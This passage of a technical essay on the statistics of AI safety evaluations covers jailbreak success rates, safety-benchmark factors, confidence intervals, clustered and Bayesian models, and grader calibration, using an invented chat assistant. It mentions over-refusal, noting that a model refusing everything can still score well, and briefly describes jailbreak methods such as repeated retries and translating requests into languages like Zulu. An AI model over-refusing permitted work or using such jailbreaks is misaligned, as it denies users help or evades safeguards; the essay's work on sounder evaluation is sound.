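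To see how much the retries contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at nearly all randomness settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with randomness. In another test, they sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to the smaller model, 50 times each at a very high randomness setting. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The graders differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but retrying alone clearly contributes a lot to the success rate.

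The definition of success can matter even more than the number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model had to judge the response specific and convincing. Of the 50 responses they reviewed from one model, 31 simply translated the request back into English.

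Changing the search procedure reversed the ranking of two attacks in the same study. The first attack led by 64% to 32%, then trailed by 16% to 66% after Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five candidate responses and gave the first fewer starting points. They did not repeat the full experiment and do not claim statistical significance, but sampling noise is very unlikely to explain a fall from 96% to 2.7%.

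Company reports have the same problem. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 gave prompt-injection results for several numbers of attempts and four kinds of use. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one kind of use, and Google had published no such evaluation for Gemini 3.x. A customer can't rank the three on this evidence.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting both per-attempt and cumulative rates, together with the policy for stopping after an early success. A defender may also want the share of prompts that at least one version of an attack can break. In the experiments in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the best version of an attack missed some prompts that other versions could break. A defender who fixed only the prompts that the best version broke would still be vulnerable on the others.

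### What a single safety score combines

Averaging across benchmarks raises the question of whether they measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, a team that included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, investigated this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026). They collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Each model answered each item once, with randomness set to zero, and each benchmark's usual grader scored the answers.

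Item response theory comes from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger test-takers. The probability of a "safe" response is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one ability per model on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete scores, they then looked for a smaller number of factors that could explain the pattern.

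A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted poorly. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) and a moderate one with contextual harm (0.65). Models that did well on two of the main harmful-request benchmarks tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous.

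Five of the eight benchmarks mainly reward refusing harmful requests, so an unweighted average would count refusal several times and hide the loss of usefulness it can cause. A model that refused everything would be useless but would still score roughly 60% or more. It would also pass the invented assistant's 5% gate with 0%. A developer who cares about usefulness needs a separate limit on unnecessary refusals.

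The evidence that one factor is too few is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. One statistical check favoured two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two and three. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm are also the only ones of the eight graded by string matching, so part of what they have in common may be the grading method.

Even a single benchmark can measure several abilities. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 models on HarmBench, one of the eight. A statistical model with separate factors for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and copyright requests predicted unseen results better than any one-factor model. This is also a problem for Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose first step assumes one ability per benchmark.

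An aggregate score can be a legitimate measurand if the developer states and defends the weights. But passing a gate on the aggregate shows only that the weighted combination is acceptable, because strong results in one part can offset a serious weakness in another.

### Definitional uncertainty

Even a careful definition leaves some vagueness. Metrologists call the effect of this vagueness definitional uncertainty, which JCGM defines as the component of measurement uncertainty that comes from the finite detail in a measurand's definition. It is the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of that quantity can achieve in practice. For example, the length of a steel bar is slightly indefinite until someone specifies the temperature, because steel expands as it warms, and a better ruler can't remove that uncertainty. In the chat assistant's case, excluding rudeness removes one ambiguity, but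 reviewers may still disagree about whether a vague hint counts as "real help".

An unclear definition of harm is easy to confuse with grader error. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one grading model 12 versions of its instructions and applied them to the same HarmBench responses. The measured harmful-response rate varied by up to 24.2 percentage points. Sensitivity was 39.6 points for copyright and zero for harassment, which may mean that copyright harm is poorly defined. But superficial rewording alone moved rates by up to 20.1 points. If the meaning stayed the same, that movement is grader error, and a more detailed definition might not fix it.

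### Reporting results under several definitions

When several definitions are reasonable, the developer should choose one for the gate and show the results under the others. Assuming the grader's labels are correct, the developer can already calculate some of those results from the 15 flagged responses.

| Definition of the rate (invented example) | Result | Compared with 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are harmful | 3.0% | Under |
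| Share of prompts with any harmful answer in ten attempts | 3.0% to 26.3% | Unknown without repeated runs |
| Share of families with at least one harmful answer | 4% to 30% | Depends on where the 15 fell |
| Rate in the worst family | 10% to 100% | Over |

The ranges are wide because the developer has not yet run the prompts repeatedly or looked at which families the flagged answers came from. Once it does, each row will have its own estimate and interval. A 5% limit that makes sense for the first row may be far too strict for the last, so the developer can't keep the same limit if it switches rows.

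If the developer instead treated 3.0% and 26.3% as the ends of a range of equally plausible values for one quantity, the standard formula would give an estimate of 14.6% with a standard uncertainty of 6.7 points. But 14.6% need not be the rate for people who ask once or for people who ask ten times. Readers could also infer from the error bar that better measurement might narrow the gap, when the two rates differ because they measure different quantities.

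There are good reasons to average over definitions. A release decision needs one answer, and a developer who picks a single definition can pick a flattering one. Some choices are also nearly arbitrary, such as which of two equally good sets of grading instructions to use. Averaging over them keeps incidental wording from determining the result, and the spread helps show how reliable the result is. In metrology, JCGM also counts definitional uncertainty as part of measurement uncertainty, which supports averaging.

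That argument works when the choices are different ways of estimating the same quantity. One can check this by imagining that everyone knew exactly how the assistant would respond to every prompt. If they would then agree on the answer, the spread between methods is uncertainty and belongs in the error bar. If they would still disagree, perhaps because one cares about first attempts and another about persistent attackers, they disagree about what to measure, and averaging their results would hide this from the people who have to decide. Fixing the gate's definition before the test addresses the worry that someone will choose a definition because it gives a flattering result.

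Social scientists have a similar practice, called multiverse or specification-curve analysis, of reporting the results of every defensible analysis. For example, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that, in survey data on immigration and welfare, pooling all countries favoured positive conclusions, while looking at changes within each country favoured negative ones. An average of the two could be near zero and suggest no relationship, which neither approach supports.

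A full list of alternatives can be too long to be useful. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, recommends choosing a small set of plausible grading setups in advance and reporting the results for each separately. In her experiment, eight setups compared the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts, and the average scores stayed between 49 and 54 out of 100. Yet on 74% of the prompts with complete results, the verdict changed in at least one run. That may be tolerable for a gate on the average score, but it would matter a great deal for a gate on the worst category or on any single harmful answer.

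## Estimating sampling uncertainty

Once the developer of the invented chat assistant has defined its measurand, it can estimate how much the 3.0% depends on the particular prompts and answers in the test. Metrologists call this a Type A evaluation, which means estimating an uncertainty from repeated observations. The calculations here treat the grader's labels as correct, because errors in the labels need a separate correction.

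### Intervals for a proportion

The simplest method is the normal approximation, which assumes that the possible results of a test follow a bell curve. For a rate p measured on n independent items, the standard uncertainty u is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval is p ± 1.96u. For 15 harmful answers in 500, p is 3%, u is 0.76 percentage points, and the interval is 1.5% to 4.5%.

This formula calculates the uncertainty from the observed rate, so a tester who happens to see few harmful answers gets a misleadingly small uncertainty, or an uncertainty of zero if they see none.

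The Wilson interval, from 1927, works from the other end. It includes every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard deviations, using the standard deviation that goes with that true rate. With a true rate of 5%, for example, the standard deviation in a test of 500 is 0.97 points. A result of 3.0% would then be 2.05 standard deviations too low, so 5% falls just outside the interval. Solving for the two ends gives

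(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the invented assistant, this is about 1.8% to 4.9%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. If a test produces 15 harmful answers, the interval's upper end is the true rate at which 15 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which 15 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. At least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, whatever that rate is, but they tend to be wider than necessary.

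| 95% interval (invented results) | 15 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 4 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.5% to 4.5% | 0% to 0% | 2.5% to 37.5% |
| Wilson | 1.8% to 4.9% | 0% to 0.76% | 8.1% to 41.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.7% to 4.9% | 0% to 0.74% | 5.7% to 43.7% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 1.8% to 4.9% | 0.01% to 0.73% | 8.2% to 41.9% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100% and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at test sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results,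 also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every test size.

The 92.5% is an average over all true rates, and coverage is lower at the low rates that matter at a safety gate. If the true harmful-answer rate is 3% and the test has 100 prompts, the normal interval contains the true rate only 80% of the time, compared with 97% for the Wilson interval. Nearly all the misses come from tests with one harmful answer or none, where the whole interval lies below 3%, so the errors mostly make the system look safer than it is. Even with 500 prompts, the normal interval contains a true rate of 3% only about 92% of the time.

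The Wilson interval is a good default for unrelated items, and the Bayesian interval is about as good. Clopper–Pearson suits a gate whose rules require guaranteed coverage. The normal approximation is fine when a test produces many harmful and many harmless answers, but Bowyer and colleagues decline to give a number of items above which it is always safe. Since the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate, there is little reason to use the normal approximation instead.

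On this evidence the invented assistant seems to clear its gate, though only by a tenth of a percentage point.

### Rare failures

A gate for a severe harm may be so low that a good system passes every test. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failure in n unrelated tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. A clean run of 500 tests shows that the rate is below about 0.6%. (The table gives 0.74% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at the upper end.)

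Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is under 1% takes 299 tests with no failures, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is 298.1. Under the Clopper–Pearson method, it takes 473 tests if one fails and 628 if two fail. The developer should choose the number of tests before starting, because adding tests after each failure until the bound falls below 1% requires a different calculation.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to eight published test sets. On AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. Kaur argues that such benchmarks still have value, since a clean result on AdvBench puts the rate below 0.57%, and seven of the eight sets are big enough to rule out a rate of 1%.

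The number of tests needed depends as much on how close the observed failure rate is to the gate as on how rare failures are. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying systems trained by reinforcement learning, shows that 45 trials without a failure are enough to demonstrate a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, but that the number grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the gate. Under a normal approximation, halving the distance to the gate quadruples the number of tests needed. For a 5% gate and one-sided 95% confidence, this gives roughly 320 independent tests if the observed rate is 3%, 1,300 if it is 4% and 5,100 if it is 4.5%.

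All these figures refer to independent tests, and it is easy to count too many. Kaur gives the example of an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the previous answers. Together, the probes count as one trial. A second trial would have to start again with a different person or random seed and carry over nothing from the first.

### Related items

The 500 prompts in the invented test are also related. They come in 50 families of ten, and an assistant that mishandles one request to get into someone else's email account is more likely to mishandle the other nine in that family. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the answers within a family are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different families, and 1 if all ten always get the same label.

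If a single answer has variance v, the total for a family of m answers has variance mv from the individual answers plus m(m − 1)ρv because they tend to go wrong together, which adds up to mv(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and multiplying u by the square root of the design effect gives the corrected uncertainty. If families differ in size, their average size is a reasonable value for m.

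If ρ is 0.15 in the invented test, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.15 = 2.35, so the 500 prompts give about as much information as 213 unrelated ones. The standard uncertainty rises from 0.76 to 1.17 percentage points, and the approximate 95% interval widens to 0.7% to 5.3%, which now includes the gate.

This interval uses the normal approximation. The Wilson formula with 213 in place of 500 gives 1.4% to 6.3%, which also contains the 5% gate. The upper end of the original Wilson interval was so close to the gate that a ρ of just over 0.01 would raise it to 5%. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which assumes a whole number of independent tests, and recommends methods that model the correlation directly.

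*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) first gave this advice for language models. It uses clustered standard errors, a method social scientists use for grouped data, which doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. To calculate the standard error, the tester adds up the answers' deviations from the overall average within each family, squares each family's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. When all families are the same size, the result is almost the same as the standard error from treating the 50 family rates as 50 observations.

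Miller found that on the DROP benchmark, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, a reading comprehension test.

With clustered errors, the developer has to look at where the 15 harmful answers fell. Three invented patterns show how much this can matter.

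| Where the 15 harmful answers fell (invented) | Clustered u | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One each in 15 families | 0.65 points | 1.7% to 4.3% |
| Five in one family, two each in two, one each in six | 1.17 points | 0.7% to 5.3% |
| Ten in one family, one each in five | 2.0 points | 0% to 6.9% |

The middle pattern has a ρ of about 0.15. In the last pattern, one family accounts for most of the result, and another set of 50 families might have included zero or three families like it.

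Some test sets are much more repetitive than this. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates an average of about 45 questions from each rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9 for all 30 models tested, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. Accounting for this correlation widened a typical interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, and the three leading models were no longer distinguishable.

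A tester who borrows ρ from elsewhere should check that it describes the same outcome. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a case where 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. For a harmful-answer rate, ρ should come from the harmful or harmless labels themselves, because severity scores, for example, may be more or less alike within a family than the labels are.

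Clustered errors need a reasonable number of families. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on them contained the true rate too rarely in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every test size. The comparison somewhat favoured this model, because the model's priors were the distributions that had generated the data. But in related simulations with mismatched priors, Bayesian intervals were still generally no worse than the normal approximation.

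A test with no failures is the hardest case, because 500 harmless answers contain no information about ρ. If the prompts are effectively independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. If each family always succeeds or fails as a whole, the developer has only 50 independent tests, and the bound is 5.8%. That is above the assistant's 5% limit, so even a perfect score on the invented test would not show that the assistant meets it. The developer would need to estimate ρ from an earlier version or a similar system.

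### Variation between runs

An AI system can also give different answers to the same prompt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this changes the scores of agents, which carry out a task in many steps. They tested three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) at two randomness settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

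Half of these runs used a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model choose the same words every time. Results still varied, with one combination ranging from 19.8% to 25.2%. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests can cause tiny differences, which can grow because an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. On one task, two runs were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) before one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The agent then looked in different places in the two runs and solved the task only in the second.

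Safety test results can vary when the same prompt is repeated. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that a small open model failed about 5.5% of the time even at a temperature of zero. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from the model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time.

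Despite both findings, one answer per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate. If a prompt has a 30% chance of producing a harmful answer, a single attempt is right on average, while a majority vote would usually record the prompt as harmless. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps* concludes that testing each prompt once systematically underestimates risk in use. That is true for a user who keeps trying, but not for the average rate in the invented gate.

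Lowering the temperature to get steadier results is a bad idea unless real users will also get that setting. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero with the same scaffold, so the change affected the measurand as well as the noise. Miller also shows that a zero temperature can increase the variation between questions. If a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, forcing it to give its most likely answer turns each chance into 0 or 100% and triples the variance between questions.

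### Why repeats cannot replace new items

Suppose a tester runs each of n unrelated prompts K times and averages the results. The squared standard uncertainty is

u² = (B + W/K)/n,

where B is the variance between the prompts' true rates and W is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. Repeats reduce only W. More prompts reduce both.

Miller gives an example in which the prompts' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes W twice B. In that case, getting two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and getting four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

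The agent results are more realistic. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points between runs. For a single run of 500 unrelated tasks, the standard uncertainty for performance on similar tasks is √(0.314 × 0.686/500), or 2.08 points. Subtracting the variance between runs leaves √(2.08² − 1.0²), or about 1.8 points, from the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs therefore reduces the standard uncertainty only from 2.08 to about 1.85 points, even though it takes ten times as many task attempts. Using the same number of attempts for one run of ten times as many tasks would reduce it to 0.66 points.

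The spread between runs is also a poor substitute for a full error bar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that rerunning the same questions can't reveal the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In the DeepSWE-preview example, reporting the standard deviation between runs would understate the uncertainty by about half.

The formula for related items also applies to repeats. N repeats with a correlation of ρ between them are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this formula to language models that rated each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

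This limit also applies to writing more variations of old scenarios. With ρ at 0.15, the developer of the invented assistant could double the test to 1,000 prompts by adding ten prompts to each of the 50 families, which would lower the standard uncertainty from 1.17 to 1.06 points, or by adding 50 new families of ten, which would lower it to 0.83. With only the original 50 families, the standard uncertainty would stay above 0.93 points however many variations the developer wrote.

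Repeats are more valuable for comparing two systems on the same questions. Both systems tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the variation between questions cancels out, leaving mostly variation between answers. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, where a typical comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to be statistically significant if it ignores that both models answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement on a fixed set of tasks takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

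Repeats are also necessary for the any-success-in-k rate, but a report has to make clear whether it is counting prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced at least one harmful answer in five samples. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The card doesn't give the number of harmful answers, so their share could be anywhere from 4 to 20 out of 1,640.

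### Mixed models, step by step

Test results may vary between families of prompts, between prompts within a family and between repeated answers to the same prompt. A mixed model estimates how much of the variation comes from each source. The developer of the invented assistant could build one as follows.

1. Treat each answer as the toss of a weighted coin that comes up harmful with probability p.
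2. Write the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), as an overall level β plus an adjustment for the family and another for the prompt. Log-odds can take any value, so the sum always corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.
3. Assume that the family adjustments follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that the prompt adjustments follow another. Estimate β and the width of each curve from the data. This takes three numbers instead of 550 separate adjustments.
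4. Convert back to a harmful-answer rate by averaging over the two curves.

Step 3 requires repeated answers to at least some prompts, because a single run can't separate differences between prompts from chance.

Step 4 is necessary because converting β directly into a rate gives the rate for a typical prompt, not the average. If the adjustments have a combined standard deviation of 1.5, an average rate of 3.0% corresponds to a rate of only 1.2% for a typical prompt. The gate limits the average, so reporting 1.2% would make the assistant look more than twice as safe as it is.

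Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to simulated data and to the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). They compared three ways of estimating performance on the wider population of similar questions: a simple average, an average over repeated trials and a mixed model. According to NIST, the three methods gave similar estimates, but the simple average gave the widest intervals and the mixed model gave the narrowest. A narrower interval is an improvement only if it still contains the true value often enough, and in the simulations the mixed model's intervals did so when the model's assumptions fitted the data.

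The mixed model also separates inconsistency from difficulty. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading tables and one on logical fallacies. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their scores varied more between questions. In the next test, a tester could therefore use more repeats for the fallacy task and more new questions for the table task.

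*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian mixed model to estimate the effect of more testing on 22 agent benchmarks. Scores on these benchmarks vary with the task and the scaffold, and models differ in which scaffolds suit them. Adding tasks averages out the variation between tasks, but not the variation due to scaffolds. The paper measures reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of variance that reflects lasting differences between models. Reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models, and even infinitely many similar tasks would add at most 0.097. Nine of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds each. Reliability was at least 0.935 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, so a developer who tests the exact system it will release avoids most of this problem.

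### Hierarchical Bayesian models and small samples

A hierarchical Bayesian model has the same layers as a mixed model, plus a prior distribution for each unknown quantity. The simplest version for the invented test uses a beta distribution for the family rates. With an average of 3% and a ρ of 0.15, this distribution has the same effect as adding 1/ρ − 1 = 5.67 imaginary answers to each family, of which 3% (0.17) are harmful. The estimated rate for a family with h harmful answers out of ten is then (h + 0.17)/15.67, which gives 1.1% for no harmful answers, 7.5% for one and 33% for five.

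Statisticians call this partial pooling, because each family's estimate also uses data from all the others. It prevents the developer from reading too much into one bad answer in ten, or none in ten. A full Bayesian model also treats the 3% and the 0.15 as uncertain and averages over their plausible values. Its interval therefore includes the uncertainty about ρ, unlike the interval from 0.7% to 5.3%.

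*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a framework and software for such models from the UK's AI Security Institute. It is partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, which are increasingly common because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. The method starts by checking whether the priors imply sensible results before anyone looks at the data. The software then draws thousands of plausible sets of values for the unknown quantities, in four separate chains. If the chains agree, the spread of the draws gives the credible intervals; otherwise, the tester can't trust the result. The tester can also fit several models and compare how well each is likely to predict new data.

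Luettgau and colleagues use a capability threshold of 25% correct answers to show why small samples are a problem. Few people would consider a model harmless at 24.9% and dangerous at 25.1%. Four successes in 20 attempts give a Wilson interval of 8% to 42%, so the true success rate could plausibly be on either side of the threshold. A hierarchical model can narrow the interval by using data from related evaluations, but only if success on those tasks helps predict success on this one.

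The first worked example in *HiBayES* also shows when the extra modelling makes little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The Bayesian model estimated its score at 47% on coding, with a 95% interval of 44% to 49%, and 84% on reasoning, with an interval of 83% to 85%. The ordinary 95% intervals are almost the same, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. *HiBayES* describes the ordinary standard errors as misleadingly narrow by comparison, but a standard error is one standard uncertainty, and a 95% interval extends about two on either side of the estimate.

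The overall scores differ more. The simple average over all questions is about 78%, while the hierarchical model's estimate is near 66%, about halfway between the two subjects. This difference comes from giving the subjects equal weight, which is a choice of measurand. One could make the same choice without the model by averaging the two subjects' percentages.

### What the models assume

Mixed and hierarchical models assume a shape for the variation between families, usually a bell curve on the log-odds scale. That shape can fit safety data poorly. For example, an assistant might handle 48 kinds of request almost perfectly and fail completely on two, and a bell curve can't represent two such separate groups. Like every other method here, the models also assume that the tested families resemble the untested ones. NIST notes that mixed models at least offer some ways to check their assumptions,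 which can reveal faults in the benchmark.

Priors matter most when failures are rare. The coding and reasoning example uses a prior for the overall level with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. This puts most scores between 12% and 88%, which is reasonable for exam-style questions. But on its own, it implies only about a 0.2% chance that the rate is below 5%. A developer who copied it for a harmful-answer gate would start out almost certain that the assistant fails, and a small test might not contain enough data to overcome the prior. With so few harmful answers, the developer should report the result under two or three reasonable priors.

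A Wilson interval is enough when the items are unrelated and each is answered once. Clustered standard errors are enough when the items fall into at least a few dozen families and the result is far from the threshold. A hierarchical model is worth the effort when there are few families or very few failures, or when someone needs a rate for each family.

When a result is as close to the threshold as the invented assistant's, more elaborate statistics can't make up for too little data. If the rate stayed at 3.0% and ρ at 0.15, the developer would need about 110 families of ten prompts to bring the upper end of the Wilson interval down to 5%. About 460 entirely unrelated prompts would be enough, which is fewer than the developer has already used.

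## Errors from graders and test environments

The interval around the invented assistant's 3.0% describes how often the automated grader flags answers, which may differ from how often the answers are harmful. Running more prompts won't reveal the grader's bias. Calibrating a grader means comparing its labels with a trusted reference, in this case the labels of trained reviewers who apply the written policy.

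Calibrating the grader against reviewers has to produce two numbers. Sensitivity (se) is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and specificity (sp) is the share of harmless answers that it leaves unflagged. A single figure for agreement with reviewers isn't enough because, when harmful answers are rare, a grader that never flags anything can still agree with reviewers on most answers.

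### Correcting the flagged rate

Suppose a share r of all answers is harmful and the grader flags a share f. Some flags fall on harmful answers (r × se of all answers) and the rest on harmless ones ((1 − r)(1 − sp) of all answers). So

f = r × se + (1 − r)(1 − sp),

and solving for r gives

true rate = (flagged rate + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. When J is 0, the flags carry no information about which answers are harmful, and the formula fails because it divides by zero.

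In the invented example, human checks find that the grader catches 90 of 100 harmful responses and wrongly flags 3 of 300 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.99. The grader flagged 15 of the 500 test responses, or 3%, so the corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.02/0.89, or about 2.2%. That is roughly 11 harmful responses in the test. The grader would catch about ten of them and wrongly flag about five of the 489 harmless ones, which accounts for the 15 flags.

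The correction can raise or lower the rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − sp)/(2 − se − sp), and too low when it is above. For the invented grader, the crossover is at 9.1%. A system exactly at the 5% gate would have a flagged rate of 5.45%, so comparing the raw rate with the gate is slightly strict. With perfect specificity and the same sensitivity, the same system would have a flagged rate of 4.5% and appear to pass.

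Real graders can be much further off. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting AI models that take audio input, human annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader missed 3 of the 186 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 harmless ones. With such a grader, an assistant that gave only harmless responses would get a measured harmful-response rate of about 14% and fail a 5% threshold.

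### Why specificity matters most when failures are rare

Nearly all of a good system's answers are harmless, so the grader has many more chances to flag a harmless answer than to miss a harmful one. An error in the specificity estimate therefore changes the corrected rate r much more than an equal error in the sensitivity estimate. A one-point error in specificity moves r by (1 − r)/J points, while a one-point error in sensitivity moves it by r/J points. The ratio is (1 − r)/r, or about 43 in the invented example.

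| Input (invented example) | Estimate | Standard uncertainty | Effect of a one-point change | Contribution to u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, allowing for related prompts | 3.0% | 1.17 points | 1.12 points | 1.31 points |
| Specificity | 99.0% | 0.57 points | 1.10 points | 0.63 points |
| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 3.0 points | 0.03 points | 0.08 points |

The developer knows the specificity about five times as precisely as the sensitivity, yet specificity contributes eight times as much uncertainty to the corrected rate. The correction depends on just three false flags. With two, the corrected rate would have been 2.6%, and with four it would have been 1.9%. The 95% Wilson interval for the false-flag rate, 0.3% to 2.9%, gives corrected rates from 3.0% down to 0.1%. The interval for sensitivity, 83% to 94%, gives corrected rates only from 2.5% down to 2.1%.

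The same problem appears in everyday monitoring. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated graders at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for education. Once real failures became rare, a false-positive rate of just 1% produced enough false flags to swamp them and overwhelm the analysts. Panels of graders helped on the critical cases, with each panel stopping as soon as one grader passed a response. A safety tester who copies this should calibrate the panel as a whole, because accepting a response on one favourable vote reduces false flags but also lets more harmful answers through.

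When the flagged rate is low, an easier remedy is to have people read every flagged answer. If reviewers confirmed ten of the 15, the estimate would be 10/(500 × 0.90), again 2.2%, and the specificity would no longer affect it. The developer has only the calibration figures so far, so the 0.63 points still apply.

Without that review, a precise correction takes many labels. *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the guide for Inspect Evals, a library of AI evaluations hosted by the UK government, warns that standard error bars miss a grader's miscalibration and suggests starting with 50 to 100 human labels. That is not enough for a 5% gate, because one false flag in 100 harmless answers is compatible with a false-flag rate anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4%. The invented developer would need about 3,000 harmless answers with human labels to bring the specificity contribution down from 0.63 to 0.2 points.

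### Intervals and tests for graded results

An honest interval has to include the uncertainty of the calibration as well as that of the test. Lee and colleagues combine them as

u² = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + r² se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²,

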